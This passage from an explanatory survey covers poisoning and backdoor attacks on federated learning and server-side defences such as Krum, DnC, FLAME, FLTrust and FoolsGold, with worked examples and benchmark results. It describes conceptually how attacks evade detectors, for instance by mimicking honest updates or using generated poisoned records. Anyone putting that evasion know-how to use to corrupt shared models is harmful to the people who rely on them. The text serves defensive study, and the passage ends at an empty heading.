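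Both rules work poorly when honest devices send different updates. Suppose three phones used in different languages each raise a different parameter by 1 and leave the other two unchanged. The server then receives the values 1, 0 and 0 for each parameter, so every median is 0 and the model learns nothing from the phones.

### Choosing the update with the closest neighbours

Krum, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* introduced, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. If the server expects at most f malicious devices among n, it gives each update the score

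$$s_i = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $C_i$ is the set of the n − f − 2 updates closest to update i. It then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

With f = 1 in the example, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates. The scores are 0.05 for 0.9, 0.02 for 1.0, 0.02 for 1.1, 0.05 for 1.2 and 156.65 for 10. The server picks 1.0 or 1.1, which tie for the lowest score.

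At most f of an update's nearest neighbours can be malicious, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. If n is at least 2f + 3, every update's score includes its distance to at least one honest neighbour. A malicious update can therefore be selected only if it is close to an honest one.

The proof also requires honest gradients to agree closely. By the formula in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), if four of 20 devices are malicious, the true gradient must be about 9.5 times as long as the typical error in an honest device's estimate of it. If eight are malicious, it must be 28 times as long. Devices can reduce their error by using more records per step, but a hundred times as many records reduces it only tenfold. The true gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, so the guarantee eventually stops applying.

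In *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of batch size with 20 devices, eight of which relabelled coats as shirts. When each device sent a gradient calculated on 1,024 Fashion-MNIST pictures, Krum held the attack success rate to 8.6%, close to the roughly 8.3% of coats that the model mistook for shirts without an attack. But when devices trained for several steps before sending their models, as in federated averaging, Krum did worse than plain averaging at batch sizes of 16 to 64. This is probably because Krum keeps only one model per round, so if that model is poisoned, no honest ones dilute it.

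Multi-Krum reduces this risk by averaging several updates with low scores. In the example, averaging the four lowest-scoring updates gives 1.05. Engineers have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum because it performs better, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds on its error are never worse than those for Krum, and are better under realistic conditions.

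### Looking along the direction where updates differ most

An attack that changes only a few of a model's parameters can be hard to detect from the distances between whole updates, because ordinary variation in the other parameters masks the change. For example, relabelling dogs as cats mainly affects the parameters that feed the model's "dog" and "cat" outputs.

Vale Tolpegin and colleagues used this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, an early demonstration that flipped labels leave a visible pattern in the updates. For each class that an attacker might be relabelling, the server takes these steps:

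1. It keeps only the part of each update that feeds the output for that class.
2. It collects these parts over many rounds and rescales them so that every parameter varies by the same amount.
3. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and plots each update along the top two.

The experiment used 50 devices, five of which took part in each of 200 rounds. Between one and ten devices (2% to 20%) were malicious. In plots of the updates from round 10 onwards, malicious and honest updates formed separate groups on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, even with a single malicious device, which would have sent about 19 of the 950 updates plotted.

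The demonstration was an easy case, because every device held a random share of the same dataset, so honest updates had little reason to differ. The method produces a plot but no rule for separating the groups, so Tolpegin and colleagues report no detection rate. A server can still benefit from identifying attackers late. When the malicious devices stopped after round 75, the model soon recovered and usually ended up as good as if they had never taken part. But if at least one malicious device took part in the final round, the finished model recognised 12 percentage points less of the attacked class on CIFAR-10 and 24 points less on Fashion-MNIST.

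Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr turned the same idea into an automatic rule in 2021, called Divide-and-Conquer or DnC. The server calculates the average update μ and the direction v in which the updates vary most around it. Each update's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$s_i = \big\langle \Delta_i - \mu,\ v \big\rangle^2$$

With one parameter there is only one direction, so the scores in the example are 3.8, 3.4, 3.0, 2.7 and 51.3. The server discards the update with the highest score and averages the other four, which gives 1.05. Finding v for millions of parameters would be slow, so DnC uses a random sample of the parameters. It repeats this with new samples and keeps only the updates that pass every time.

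DnC assumes that malicious devices are a minority and that the operator can roughly estimate their number. The server uses this estimate to decide how many updates to discard. DnC also assumes that malicious updates push the model in a common direction and that this push stands out from the differences among honest updates. The server discards the updates with the highest scores even in a round with no malicious devices.

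### Sorting updates into groups

Clustering methods divide the updates into groups and treat the largest group as honest. Auror, which Shiqi Shen and colleagues proposed in 2016, does this one parameter at a time with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of group centres so that the total squared distance from each value to its nearest centre is as small as possible:

$$\min_{c_1,\, c_2} \sum_i \min\big\{(\Delta_i - c_1)^2,\ (\Delta_i - c_2)^2\big\}$$

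In the example, the two groups have centres at 1.05 and 10. But when k-means is set to find two groups, it splits the updates even if they are all honest. Without the malicious device, it would produce {0.9, 1.0} and {1.1, 1.2}. Auror therefore uses only parameters whose centres are far apart, and here the distance is 8.95 with the attacker and 0.2 without. It excludes a device that falls into the smaller group on many such parameters. This assumes that attackers are a minority and that honest devices have similar data. If their data differs, the smaller group may be honest devices whose users write in another language.

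FLAME, which Thien Duc Nguyen and colleagues published in 2022 as a defence against backdoors, combines rejection with shrinking. It compares the directions of the devices' models by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\, \lVert b\rVert}$$

One defence compares the directions of each pair of updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server then uses a clustering algorithm to look for a dense group containing more than half of the devices, and rejects the updates from all other devices. It shrinks any remaining update that is longer than the median length, averages the updates and adds a little noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

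In the example, all five updates point the same way, so FLAME would reject none of them. The median length is 1.1, so the server would shrink both the update of length 10 and the honest update of length 1.2 to 1.1. The average would then be 1.04 before the server adds noise. FLAME can run without being given the number of attackers, but it does require that most devices be honest and submit similar models.

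### Comparing with an update the server trusts

All of these clustering rules, like the median and Krum, fail if malicious devices form a majority. FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids this by letting the server take part in training. The server holds a small clean dataset, typically about 100 examples, and computes its own update $\Delta_0$ in every round. A device's weight depends on how well its direction agrees with the server's:

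$$a_k = \max\big\{0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big\}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_j}\sum_k a_k\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

The last fraction rescales every update to the length of the server's own. If the server's update is 1.0, all five devices' updates in the example point in the same direction as it does, so the server gives them equal weight and rescales each to 1.0, which makes the result 1.0. If the attacker had sent −10 instead, that update would have a cosine of −1 and a weight of zero.

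Comparing each device's update with one computed from the server's own clean examples can, in principle, work with any share of malicious devices. But 100 clean examples may be enough for handwritten digits and far too few for a phone keyboard. The server also gives no weight to an honest device whose update points away from its own, which can happen when the device's data differ from the server's sample.

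### Devices that are too alike, or unlike their own past

FoolsGold, by Clement Fung and colleagues (2020), reverses the usual assumption that outliers are suspicious. It defends against Sybil attacks, because one attacker's fake devices all pursue the same goal and so send similar updates. Honest people's data differ, so their updates should differ too. The server adds up each device's updates over all rounds into a history $H_k$ and gives the device a weight of about

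$$1 - \max_{j \ne k} \cos(H_k, H_j)$$

A device whose closest match has a similarity of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.7, while two fake devices with a similarity of 0.99 to each other get 0.01 each. Further steps protect honest devices that happen to resemble a fake one, and push the weights towards 0 or 1.

FoolsGold sets no limit on the number of fake devices, and in principle a larger group is no harder to spot. But because it looks for devices that send similar updates, it can't detect a single attacker, and it penalises honest devices with similar data. Heterogeneous data helps FoolsGold, although it makes detection harder for the other methods.

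FLDetector, which Zaixi Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, compares each device with its own past. An honest device trains on much the same records each time, so its update should change only because the shared model has changed. The server predicts the update in round t as

$$\hat{\Delta}_k^{\,t} = \Delta_k^{\,t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where H is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how updates change as the model moves. A device's suspicion score is the average gap between its predicted and actual updates over recent rounds. If the scores fall into two clear groups, the server removes the devices in the higher one.

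Suppose the parameter has risen by 1 since the last round and H is −0.4. A device that sent 1.5 last time should now send about 1.1, so an update of 1.2 is unremarkable. A device that sent 1.2 last time should now send about 0.8, so an update of 10 would be far off. But a device that sent 10 both times would be off by only 0.4, because its predicted update is 9.6. The method therefore detects erratic updates better than it detects consistently large ones.

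FoolsGold's histories and FLDetector's predictions both require the server to recognise the same devices from round to round. This is realistic for hospitals or factory sensors, but not for most phone systems.

### Giving suspicious updates less weight

Tian and colleagues chose not to reject outliers, because the model can also learn from an honest device with unusual data. The server compares each update with the median of each parameter. If two devices deviate from the median in broadly the same direction, each gives the other a vote of +1, and otherwise −1. A device's total votes determine how much confidence it gains in that round. With 20 devices, it gains 0.5 for a total below −2, 1 for a total from −2 to 0, and the total itself if that is positive. A device's weight is its share of all the confidence gained so far.

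In one test, eight of the 20 devices replaced every label with a random wrong one. With CIFAR-10 data spread evenly across the devices, the voting method reached 60.3% accuracy and plain averaging reached 46.2%, compared with 70.5% for plain averaging without an attack. With heterogeneous data, the voting method reached 53.5% and plain averaging reached 46.1%.

A variant that added up the cosine similarities themselves, instead of votes, reached only 1.4% accuracy on the evenly spread data. Tian and colleagues suggest that similarities become uninformative in models with many parameters. The weighting formula probably made this worse, because it made each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score. A device whose similarities added up to five more than another's got about 148 times the weight. Differences this large amount to rejecting most devices, including honest ones.

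### Testing the model behind an update

The server can also add an update to the shared model and test how the result behaves. One tool for this is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on normal examples reconstructs those well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning sign. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied an early version directly to the updates, but training it required many updates already known to be unpoisoned.

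In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (2022), Raza, Li and colleagues trained a reference model on a public dataset and recorded its activations, the intermediate values a network calculates on the way to its answer. They used these to train a second program, the auditor, to recognise normal activations. To check a device's model, the server runs it on public test data and counts how often the auditor classifies the activations as abnormal.

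In a heartbeat-classification test, the auditor flagged 15% of cases even for the reference model. Raza and colleagues added a margin of 10 percentage points, the difference between the reference model's results on its test and training data, and rejected any device with more than 25% of cases flagged. The two honest devices stayed between about 10% and 22%. The malicious device reached 48% when it swapped the labels of two classes and over 95% under seven other attacks. The results were similar for recognising activities such as walking and sitting, and the server rejected every poisoned update.

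The test used only three devices, one of them malicious. One honest device came within three points of the threshold, so a larger and more varied population would probably produce false alarms. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that slight poisoning can stay below the threshold, particularly if many devices coordinate. The method also needs a public dataset that covers every class, and someone the participants trust to maintain that dataset and the auditor.

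Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, removed the need for test data by feeding the models random noise. All devices start from the same shared model, so honestly trained copies should react to noise in similar ways. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It generates 100 random inputs, runs them through the current shared model and averages the activations in each layer.
2. It trains an autoencoder to reconstruct those averages, with a separate part for each layer so that large layers don't dominate.
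3. It runs the same inputs through each device's model and measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.
4. It rejects devices whose error is more than λ standard deviations above the average error, where λ is a number the operator chooses, and averages the rest.

The inequality printed in the paper is reversed. As written, it would keep only the suspicious devices, but the surrounding text makes clear that they should be removed.

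Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA with 50 devices, between one and ten of them malicious, on handwritten characters and Fashion-MNIST. The attacks included corrupted pictures, flipped labels and backdoors. Models trained with FedNIA were more accurate overall than those trained with the other defences tested, including the median and norm bounding with an adaptive limit, and the differences were statistically significant. The researchers report the accuracy of the finished models but not how many malicious devices the detector caught or how many honest ones it rejected.

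Honest devices in the Fashion-MNIST test were much more alike than real phones are. The data was described as heterogeneous because each device received a random share, but dividing 60,000 pictures among 50 devices gives each one 1,200, or about 120 per class, and chance alone changes the number per class by only ten or so.

The threshold has the weakness described earlier. If 20% of the devices are malicious and have similar errors, λ must be below two to catch any of them. The autoencoder also learns what is normal from the shared model, so a backdoor introduced in an earlier round becomes part of its baseline for normal.

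### Attackers who behave honestly in some rounds

A malicious device can send honest updates in some rounds and poisoned ones in others. This builds a good record with any defence that tracks reputation. It also makes the number of attackers in a round unpredictable, while Krum and the trimmed mean require that number to be set in advance.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such attackers. It evaluates updates afresh each round, so a device's past good behaviour doesn't count in its favour. It doesn't assume that most devices are honest, but the server must know of at least two that certainly are. The detector uses PCA to reduce the updates to two dimensions, then groups them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points within a set radius of each other and treats isolated points as noise. It sets the radius using the distances between the known honest devices'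 updates and treats the group containing those updates as honest.

Suppose the server knows that the devices sending 1.0 and 1.2 in the running example are honest. The radius is then 0.2, which links 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 but leaves 10 isolated. Several attackers could try to exploit this by sending 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and so on, each within 0.2 of the one before. EnCAgg therefore also requires every update in the group to lie within three radii of a known honest one, which excludes anything above 1.8.

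The grouping may also isolate honest devices with unusual data. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, and the server runs the grouping again. An honest update that was slightly too far from the group can then join it through one of these points, which the server later discards. In the one test that measured this step, removing it lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points. Leaving out the reduction to two dimensions lowered them by about 0.7 points.

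In the main tests, 20 devices trained an image classifier, and each malicious device decided in every round whether to attack. With no attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 81.6% with the defence and 82.0% with plain averaging. Under three attacks, accuracy with the defence stayed between 80.6% and 81.9% when two devices were malicious, and between 80.4% and 81.5% when 12 were. With 12 malicious devices, accuracy under plain averaging fell below 17%. In a news-recommendation test where 40 of the 50 devices were malicious, the defence's main ranking score fell to 62.3, from 65.2 without an attack.

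Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and hid the malicious changes in directions that the two-dimensional view leaves out. Accuracy, apparently on MNIST, was 97.5% when 10% of devices were malicious and 94.7% when 60% were.

These are strong results against a malicious majority, but they depend on the devices the server knows to be honest. If it knows only two and their data is similar, the radius will be small and many other honest devices will fall outside the group. A consortium of 20 hospitals might vouch for two of its members. A keyboard company could run a few phones of its own, but its employees' typing would not represent that of millions of users well.

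### Screening records on the device

All the methods so far examine what a device sends. A device can also check its own records before training, when they can still be inspected directly. Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, did this with confident learning, a technique for finding wrong labels.

The device splits its records into, say, five parts and trains five models, leaving out a different part each time. Each model predicts class probabilities for the records left out of its training. For every class j, the device calculates a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the models assign to class j for the records labelled j. It removes a record if the models assign some other class a probability above both that class's threshold and the probability of the record's own label.

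For example, suppose the models give pictures labelled "dog" an average dog probability of 0.7. If a picture labelled "cat" gets a dog probability of 0.8 and a cat probability of 0.1, the device treats it as a mislabelled dog and leaves it out of training.

In a simulation of 15 devices, some with altered labels, this method found over 88% of the mislabelled records on MNIST and 86% on Fashion-MNIST, with about 5% false positives. If the 5% refers to correct records, then on a device with 1,000 records, 100 of them mislabelled, the method would remove 88 bad records and 45 good ones, reducing the mislabelled share from 10% to about 1.4%.

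The method stops working once more than about 35% of the labels are wrong, because the checking models learn from the same records. If most dogs are labelled "cat", the models learn that dogs are cats. A backdoor could probably go undetected for a similar reason. If every picture with a white patch is labelled "bird", the checking models learn that rule and do not flag it. Ovi and Gangopadhyay tested only mislabelled records.

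One proposed check on the server looks for devices with too many false labels. Each device runs its records through its own model and sends the server a compressed version of the activations and the labels. The server groups these by class and compares the groups across devices. In a demonstration on MNIST, a device that had swapped the labels 0 and 1 had those two groups swapped, and one that had labelled pictures of vehicles as digits had all its groups in the wrong positions. In another test, five of 25 devices were malicious and the shared model had not converged after 75 rounds. Once the server excluded those five, the model converged within 25 rounds on evenly spread data and 40 on heterogeneous data. The check requires devices to send information about every record, which gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

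Both methods rely on the device to run the check and report truthfully. Ovi and Gangopadhyay suggest that each device could send the server a "health score" for its data, but an attacker who controls the device can report a perfect score or make up the activations. Screening, like record sampling, therefore protects only honest owners whose data someone else has altered, unless attestation or protected server hardware removes the need to trust the device.

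## Why do detectors miss attacks and reject honest devices?

Detectors miss attacks and reject honest devices because honest updates differ from one another, and a malicious update can lie well within their normal range. A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also rejects more honest devices.

### Small errors that add up

Suppose a model has one parameter and 100 devices take part in each round, 20 of them malicious. The honest updates average +0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, and every malicious device sends −0.9, which is one standard deviation below that average. About 16% of the honest updates, or 13 of the 80, are below −0.9. If the server discards the 20 lowest updates, it removes those 13 honest ones and only 7 malicious ones.

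If the server keeps every update, the average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = −0.1. The model moves backwards as fast as it would have moved forwards without the attack, so after 100 rounds it is near −10 instead of +10. The differences between honest devices mostly cancel out, leaving a random error of only about 0.9 over the same 100 rounds, while the malicious errors add up because they all point the same way.

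A cleverer rule would not help much. If the malicious updates vary as much as the honest ones, the two groups form overlapping bell curves. When their centres are δ standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them misses a share of the malicious devices equal to

$$\Phi(-\delta/2)$$

and wrongly flags the same share of honest ones. Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At δ = 1 both error rates are 31%, and no other test of a single update can lower one without raising the other. To bring both down to 5%, the centres would have to be 3.3 standard deviations apart.

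Real updates have millions of parameters, which gives the server more to examine but the attacker more places to hide a small change. If a million parameters each vary by about 0.001 between honest devices, an honest update lies about √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1 from the average. A malicious update that differs from the average by 0.001 in every parameter, always in the harmful direction, lies just as far away. Its distance to a typical honest update is about 1.4, the same as between two honest updates, so a rule such as Krum that compares only distances cannot tell them apart. If the malicious updates resemble one another, Krum may even select them over honest ones. DnC is more likely to catch them because it looks for a direction that many updates share.

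### More varied data gives attackers more room

Honest updates vary because training is noisy and people's data differ, and the two variances add. If noise contributes a variance of 1 and data differences contribute 3, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 3) = 2. That is twice the standard deviation from noise alone, so an attacker can push an update twice as far before it stands out.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) pointed out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that most defences of the time assumed identical data on every device, and they designed attacks that exploited this assumption. Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues (2025) later compared defences on similar and heterogeneous data in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, which presents the FLPoison benchmark. Two of the attacks they tested, MinMax and MinSum,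 keep malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as honest updates are to one another. On MNIST digits, with devices that sent an update after every training step, models under these attacks averaged 87% to 88% accuracy across the tested defences when all devices held similar data, but only 26% to 28% when the data were heterogeneous. Without an attack, heterogeneity lowered accuracy only from 96.9% to 93.7%.

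The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy under the same two attacks fell from about 67% to 50%, but it also fell from 74.7% to 63.0% without an attack. When devices trained for several passes before sending an update, heterogeneity made almost no difference to these attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Four ways to pass as honest

Staying within the normal variation is the best-known approach. Gilad Baruch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2019 under the title *A Little Is Enough*.

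Other attacks exploit the fact that robust rules such as the median and Krum do not guarantee that the server's result points the same way as the true honest average. Their proofs only limit the distance between the two. If the honest average is +0.1 and the rule can be off by 0.3, the result may be −0.2, which moves the model backwards. The risk grows late in training, when the honest average shrinks towards zero while individual updates still vary.

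An "edge-case" backdoor uses inputs that hardly any honest device has, such as an unusual style of handwriting, so almost no honest training counteracts it. Neurotoxin, a related attack from 2022, also helps its backdoor last by changing only parameters that honest updates rarely alter.

The hardest attack to detect is the "mimic" attack, in which malicious devices copy the update of one honest device, giving that device's data too much weight. Suppose a round has eight honest phones, one of them used in German, and two malicious phones that copy the German one. German then has three-tenths of the weight instead of one-eighth. A server can't detect this by inspecting updates one at a time, because the copied update is genuine, but it might notice the duplicates. In the FLPoison tests with heterogeneous data and single-step training, the attack lowered average accuracy by only 2.5 points on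 MNIST and 6.5 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who avoids detection has to do less damage per update. On CIFAR-10, crude attacks that sent random noise or reversed updates left models at 50% to 54% accuracy on average, while the *A Little Is Enough* attack left them at 70%, about one point below their accuracy without an attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute part of the crude attacks' success to defences that check for subtle patterns but don't protect against large errors. They also note that the original formula set the strength of *A Little Is Enough* too low for this dataset.

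### Making honest updates more alike

The server can narrow the normal range by having each device send its momentum (the running average of its recent gradients) instead of only the latest one. If the old average keeps a weight of β and the new gradient gets 1 − β, the variance of the noise shrinks to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$$

of its original size. With β = 0.9 this is about 5%, so the standard deviation of the noise falls by more than three-quarters. A steady malicious push doesn't shrink, because averaging the same error many times leaves it unchanged. In the one-parameter example, plain averages over 16 rounds would raise the gap between honest and malicious devices from one standard deviation to four, and both error rates would drop from 31% to 2.3%.

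In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi combined momentum with centred clipping, which limits how far each device's contribution can lie from the server's previous result. The combination outperformed every other defence they tested. But the server sends out its previous result, so the attacker can see it too. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) used that result to design an attack that gets around centred clipping, then proposed an improved version of the defence.

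Momentum reduces noise but not lasting differences in data. With the variances of 1 and 3 used above, β = 0.9 reduces the total standard deviation only from 2 to about 1.75. Momentum also requires the same devices to keep coming back, which phones seldom do.

Averaging across devices reduces both kinds of variation and works within a single round. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed "bucketing", in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. With groups of two, the standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.4. An honest phone with unusual data also stands out less once the server has averaged its update with another.

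However, one malicious device can spoil a whole group. If four of 20 devices are malicious and all 20 are paired, up to four of the ten groups contain an attacker, so the malicious share can double from 20% to 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, groups of s devices multiply the malicious share by s. It also points out that random grouping may put similar devices together, in which case it does not reduce the differences between groups. Its alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with an average of those closest to it. Mixing keeps the number of updates the same, so the malicious share does not grow. It also estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing in the paper's experiments.

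### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious phones and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 0.1% of a million phones are malicious, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 malicious phones and 49,950 of the 999,000 honest ones, so only about 2% of the flagged phones are malicious.

In general, if a share q of devices is malicious, the detector catches a share c of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, then the proportion of its alarms that are correct is

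$$\frac{q\,c}{q\,c + (1-q)\,f}$$

When 20% of devices are malicious, about 83% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A laboratory test with that share is therefore a poor guide to how trustworthy an alarm would be in a keyboard app. If only 0.1% of devices were malicious, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 honest phones for half its alarms to be correct. In the bell-curve example, doing that while still catching 95% of attackers would require the two groups to be about 4.75 standard deviations apart instead of 3.3.

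The harm from false alarms depends on how the server responds to them. In a round of 6,500 phones, 0.1% of them malicious, the detector would discard about six malicious updates and 325 honest ones. Losing a random 5% of the honest updates would hardly slow training, but banning the flagged phones or accusing their owners would be much harder to justify.

Repeated checks can help if the mistakes are independent. If the server acted only after flagging a device in three out of three rounds, it would catch 86% of malicious devices and wrongly act against only 0.0125% of honest ones. Even if only 0.1% of devices were malicious, 87% of its alarms would be correct. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A phone whose owner types in a rare language will look unusual in every round, so three flags may be little better evidence of an attack than one.

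### Seventeen defences on the same test

Defences are difficult to compare because, as Raj and colleagues note, studies use different datasets, attacks and ways of dividing the data. FLPoison tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations, using two datasets, two training procedures, and data that was either similar or different across devices.

The table shows some of the benchmark's MNIST results. The accuracy figures are averages over the model-poisoning attacks with single-step training. The attack success rates are averages over the data-poisoning attacks, both training procedures and both kinds of data. Some attacks in the benchmark's data-poisoning category manipulate updates as well as records.

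| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, similar data | Accuracy under model poisoning, heterogeneous data | Attack success under data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| Norm bounding | 82.6% | 61.8% | 75.6% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 29.1% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 52.1% | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 53.2% |
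| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 18.8% |

Every defence did worse against model poisoning when the data was heterogeneous. FLTrust's performance fell the least, but its server held clean examples from the same distribution as the devices' data, an advantage few real systems could match.

The attackers were also unusually numerous, apparently 24 of 50 devices (48%) on MNIST and four of 20 (20%) on CIFAR-10. If so, Krum's guarantee didn't apply on MNIST, because it requires at least 51 devices to tolerate 24 malicious ones. Bucketing was worse off there. About 73% of random pairs would contain an attacker, so most of the group averages that reached Krum would be contaminated. These results show what happens when a defence's assumptions fail, but they don't show that Krum or bucketing is worthless against a small minority of attackers.

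The same caution applies to norm bounding. It hardly affected data poisoning here but worked well in the experiments with at most 1% malicious devices. By the earlier formula, if 48% of devices are malicious, they can push the model 480 times as far as 0.1% can.

In a separate MNIST test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues varied the malicious share from 10% to 48%. Average accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC.

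The order changed on CIFAR-10, where Krum held the average success of data poisoning to 9.0% and FLTrust only to 46.3%. Krum may have done better there because it faced far fewer attackers. FLTrust's weaker result suggests that a trusted reference is less useful against backdoors on harder images, perhaps because an update can match the server's general direction and still carry a backdoor.

FLPoison did not test device sampling, since every device took part in every round. Full participation also favoured defences that use a device's history, because they received an update from every device each round.

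### Attackers that do not need to coordinate

Many attacks that stay within the normal range assume that malicious devices share information, either to measure how much honest updates vary or to agree on what to send. Coordinating 200,000 infected phones would be difficult and might expose the attack. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need this coordination. Each malicious device uses only its own data and the shared models it has received to estimate how large a deviation the server is likely to accept. The devices still push the model in compatible directions because the malware gives them the same aim.

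They tested the attack against plain averaging and nine defences, with 20% of devices malicious unless stated otherwise. On MNIST, accuracy without an attack was between 93% and 96%. The more effective version of XFED lowered it by the following amounts:

| Defence | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FLTrust | 7.4 |
| Median | 12.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 |
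| FoolsGold | 36.1 |
| FLAME | 79.2 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 |

Mouri and colleagues say that XFED bypasses eight of the nine defences, all but FLTrust, but they count a loss of 12 points as a bypass as well as a collapse. The four defences that collapsed all select updates by grouping or filtering them, whereas the simpler statistical rules kept the model usable. FoolsGold, which looks for devices that behave alike, gave erratic results as the number of attackers changed.

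On MNIST, 5% malicious devices were enough for the attack to break FoolsGold and the four defences that collapsed. The attack also worked in a simulation of 50,000 devices with 500 drawn at random per round, where it did more damage than other attacks under nearly every defence except FLTrust. If 20% of devices are malicious, a malicious majority in such a round is practically impossible, so the detectors failed even though random sampling prevented a malicious majority.

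Mouri and colleagues reject Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that plain averaging is enough to protect deployed systems. But they tested attacks in which 1% to 30% of devices were malicious, while Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% realistic for manipulated updates. An attack that needs no coordination is easier to run, but infecting the phones is just as hard. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how many phones an attacker could take over, which neither measured.

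### Poisoned records that look real

An attacker can also generate false records with an image-producing network and let the device train on them normally. The resulting update comes from real training, so it has fewer of the oddities that detectors look for.

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pictures from industrial inspection. Its generator produces images that resemble one class but carry the label of another, so the model learns to confuse those two classes and still handles the rest fairly well. The test used 20 devices, 40% of them malicious, with ten taking part in each round. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on average. This was 16 to 31 percentage points better than earlier attacks, although the paper's abstract presents the 84% itself as the improvement.

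With a defence in place, the attack succeeded 56.5% of the time against FLAME on pictures of power-line faults, 70% against RLR on steel defects, and 75% against Krum on textures. RLR adjusts the size of the server's step when devices' updates look abnormal. Earlier attacks succeeded between 9% and 55% of the time in the same tests. Each defence faced the attack on a different dataset, so the results cannot be used to rank the defences. The FLAME figure probably comes from 23 test pictures, since 13 out of 23 is 56.5%. Krum's guarantee again did not apply, because a typical round had ten devices, four of them malicious, and the guarantee would require 11 devices.

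In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to lower overall accuracy instead. They used a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise, because older generators produced records so alike that the resulting updates clustered suspiciously. In their simulation, the server drew 20 of 100 devices per round.

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the attack against eight detectors on Fashion-MNIST, including DnC and methods based on PCA and k-means. The detectors caught flipped labels well and added noise moderately well, but did poorly against generated records, and PCDM was the hardest to detect. The researchers scored each detector by giving 60% of the weight to catching attackers and 40% to accepting honest devices. The score doesn't account for how rare attackers are, so a detector that flags every device gets 60 out of 100 and one that flags none gets 40, even though the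 second would be far more useful on a real phone network.

They also tested plain averaging and three robust rules on harder image sets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. SignGuard filters updates by their length and the signs of their parameter changes, and LASA filters them layer by layer.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
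|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.3% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 55.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| SignGuard | 89.9% | 85.3% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| LASA | 92.0% | 85.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

Multi-Krum lost less than one point of accuracy to this attack on CIFAR-10, although the paper calls the attack a substantial threat to all the defences. It lost much more when nobody was attacking. It was then 6.7 points less accurate than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, probably because it discards useful honest updates. Using Multi-Krum would have reduced accuracy more than the attack did, since plain averaging with 30% malicious devices was still more accurate than Multi-Krum with none on both datasets. A defence can avoid this loss in some cases, as LASA was slightly more accurate than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

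### Honest people whose data looks suspicious

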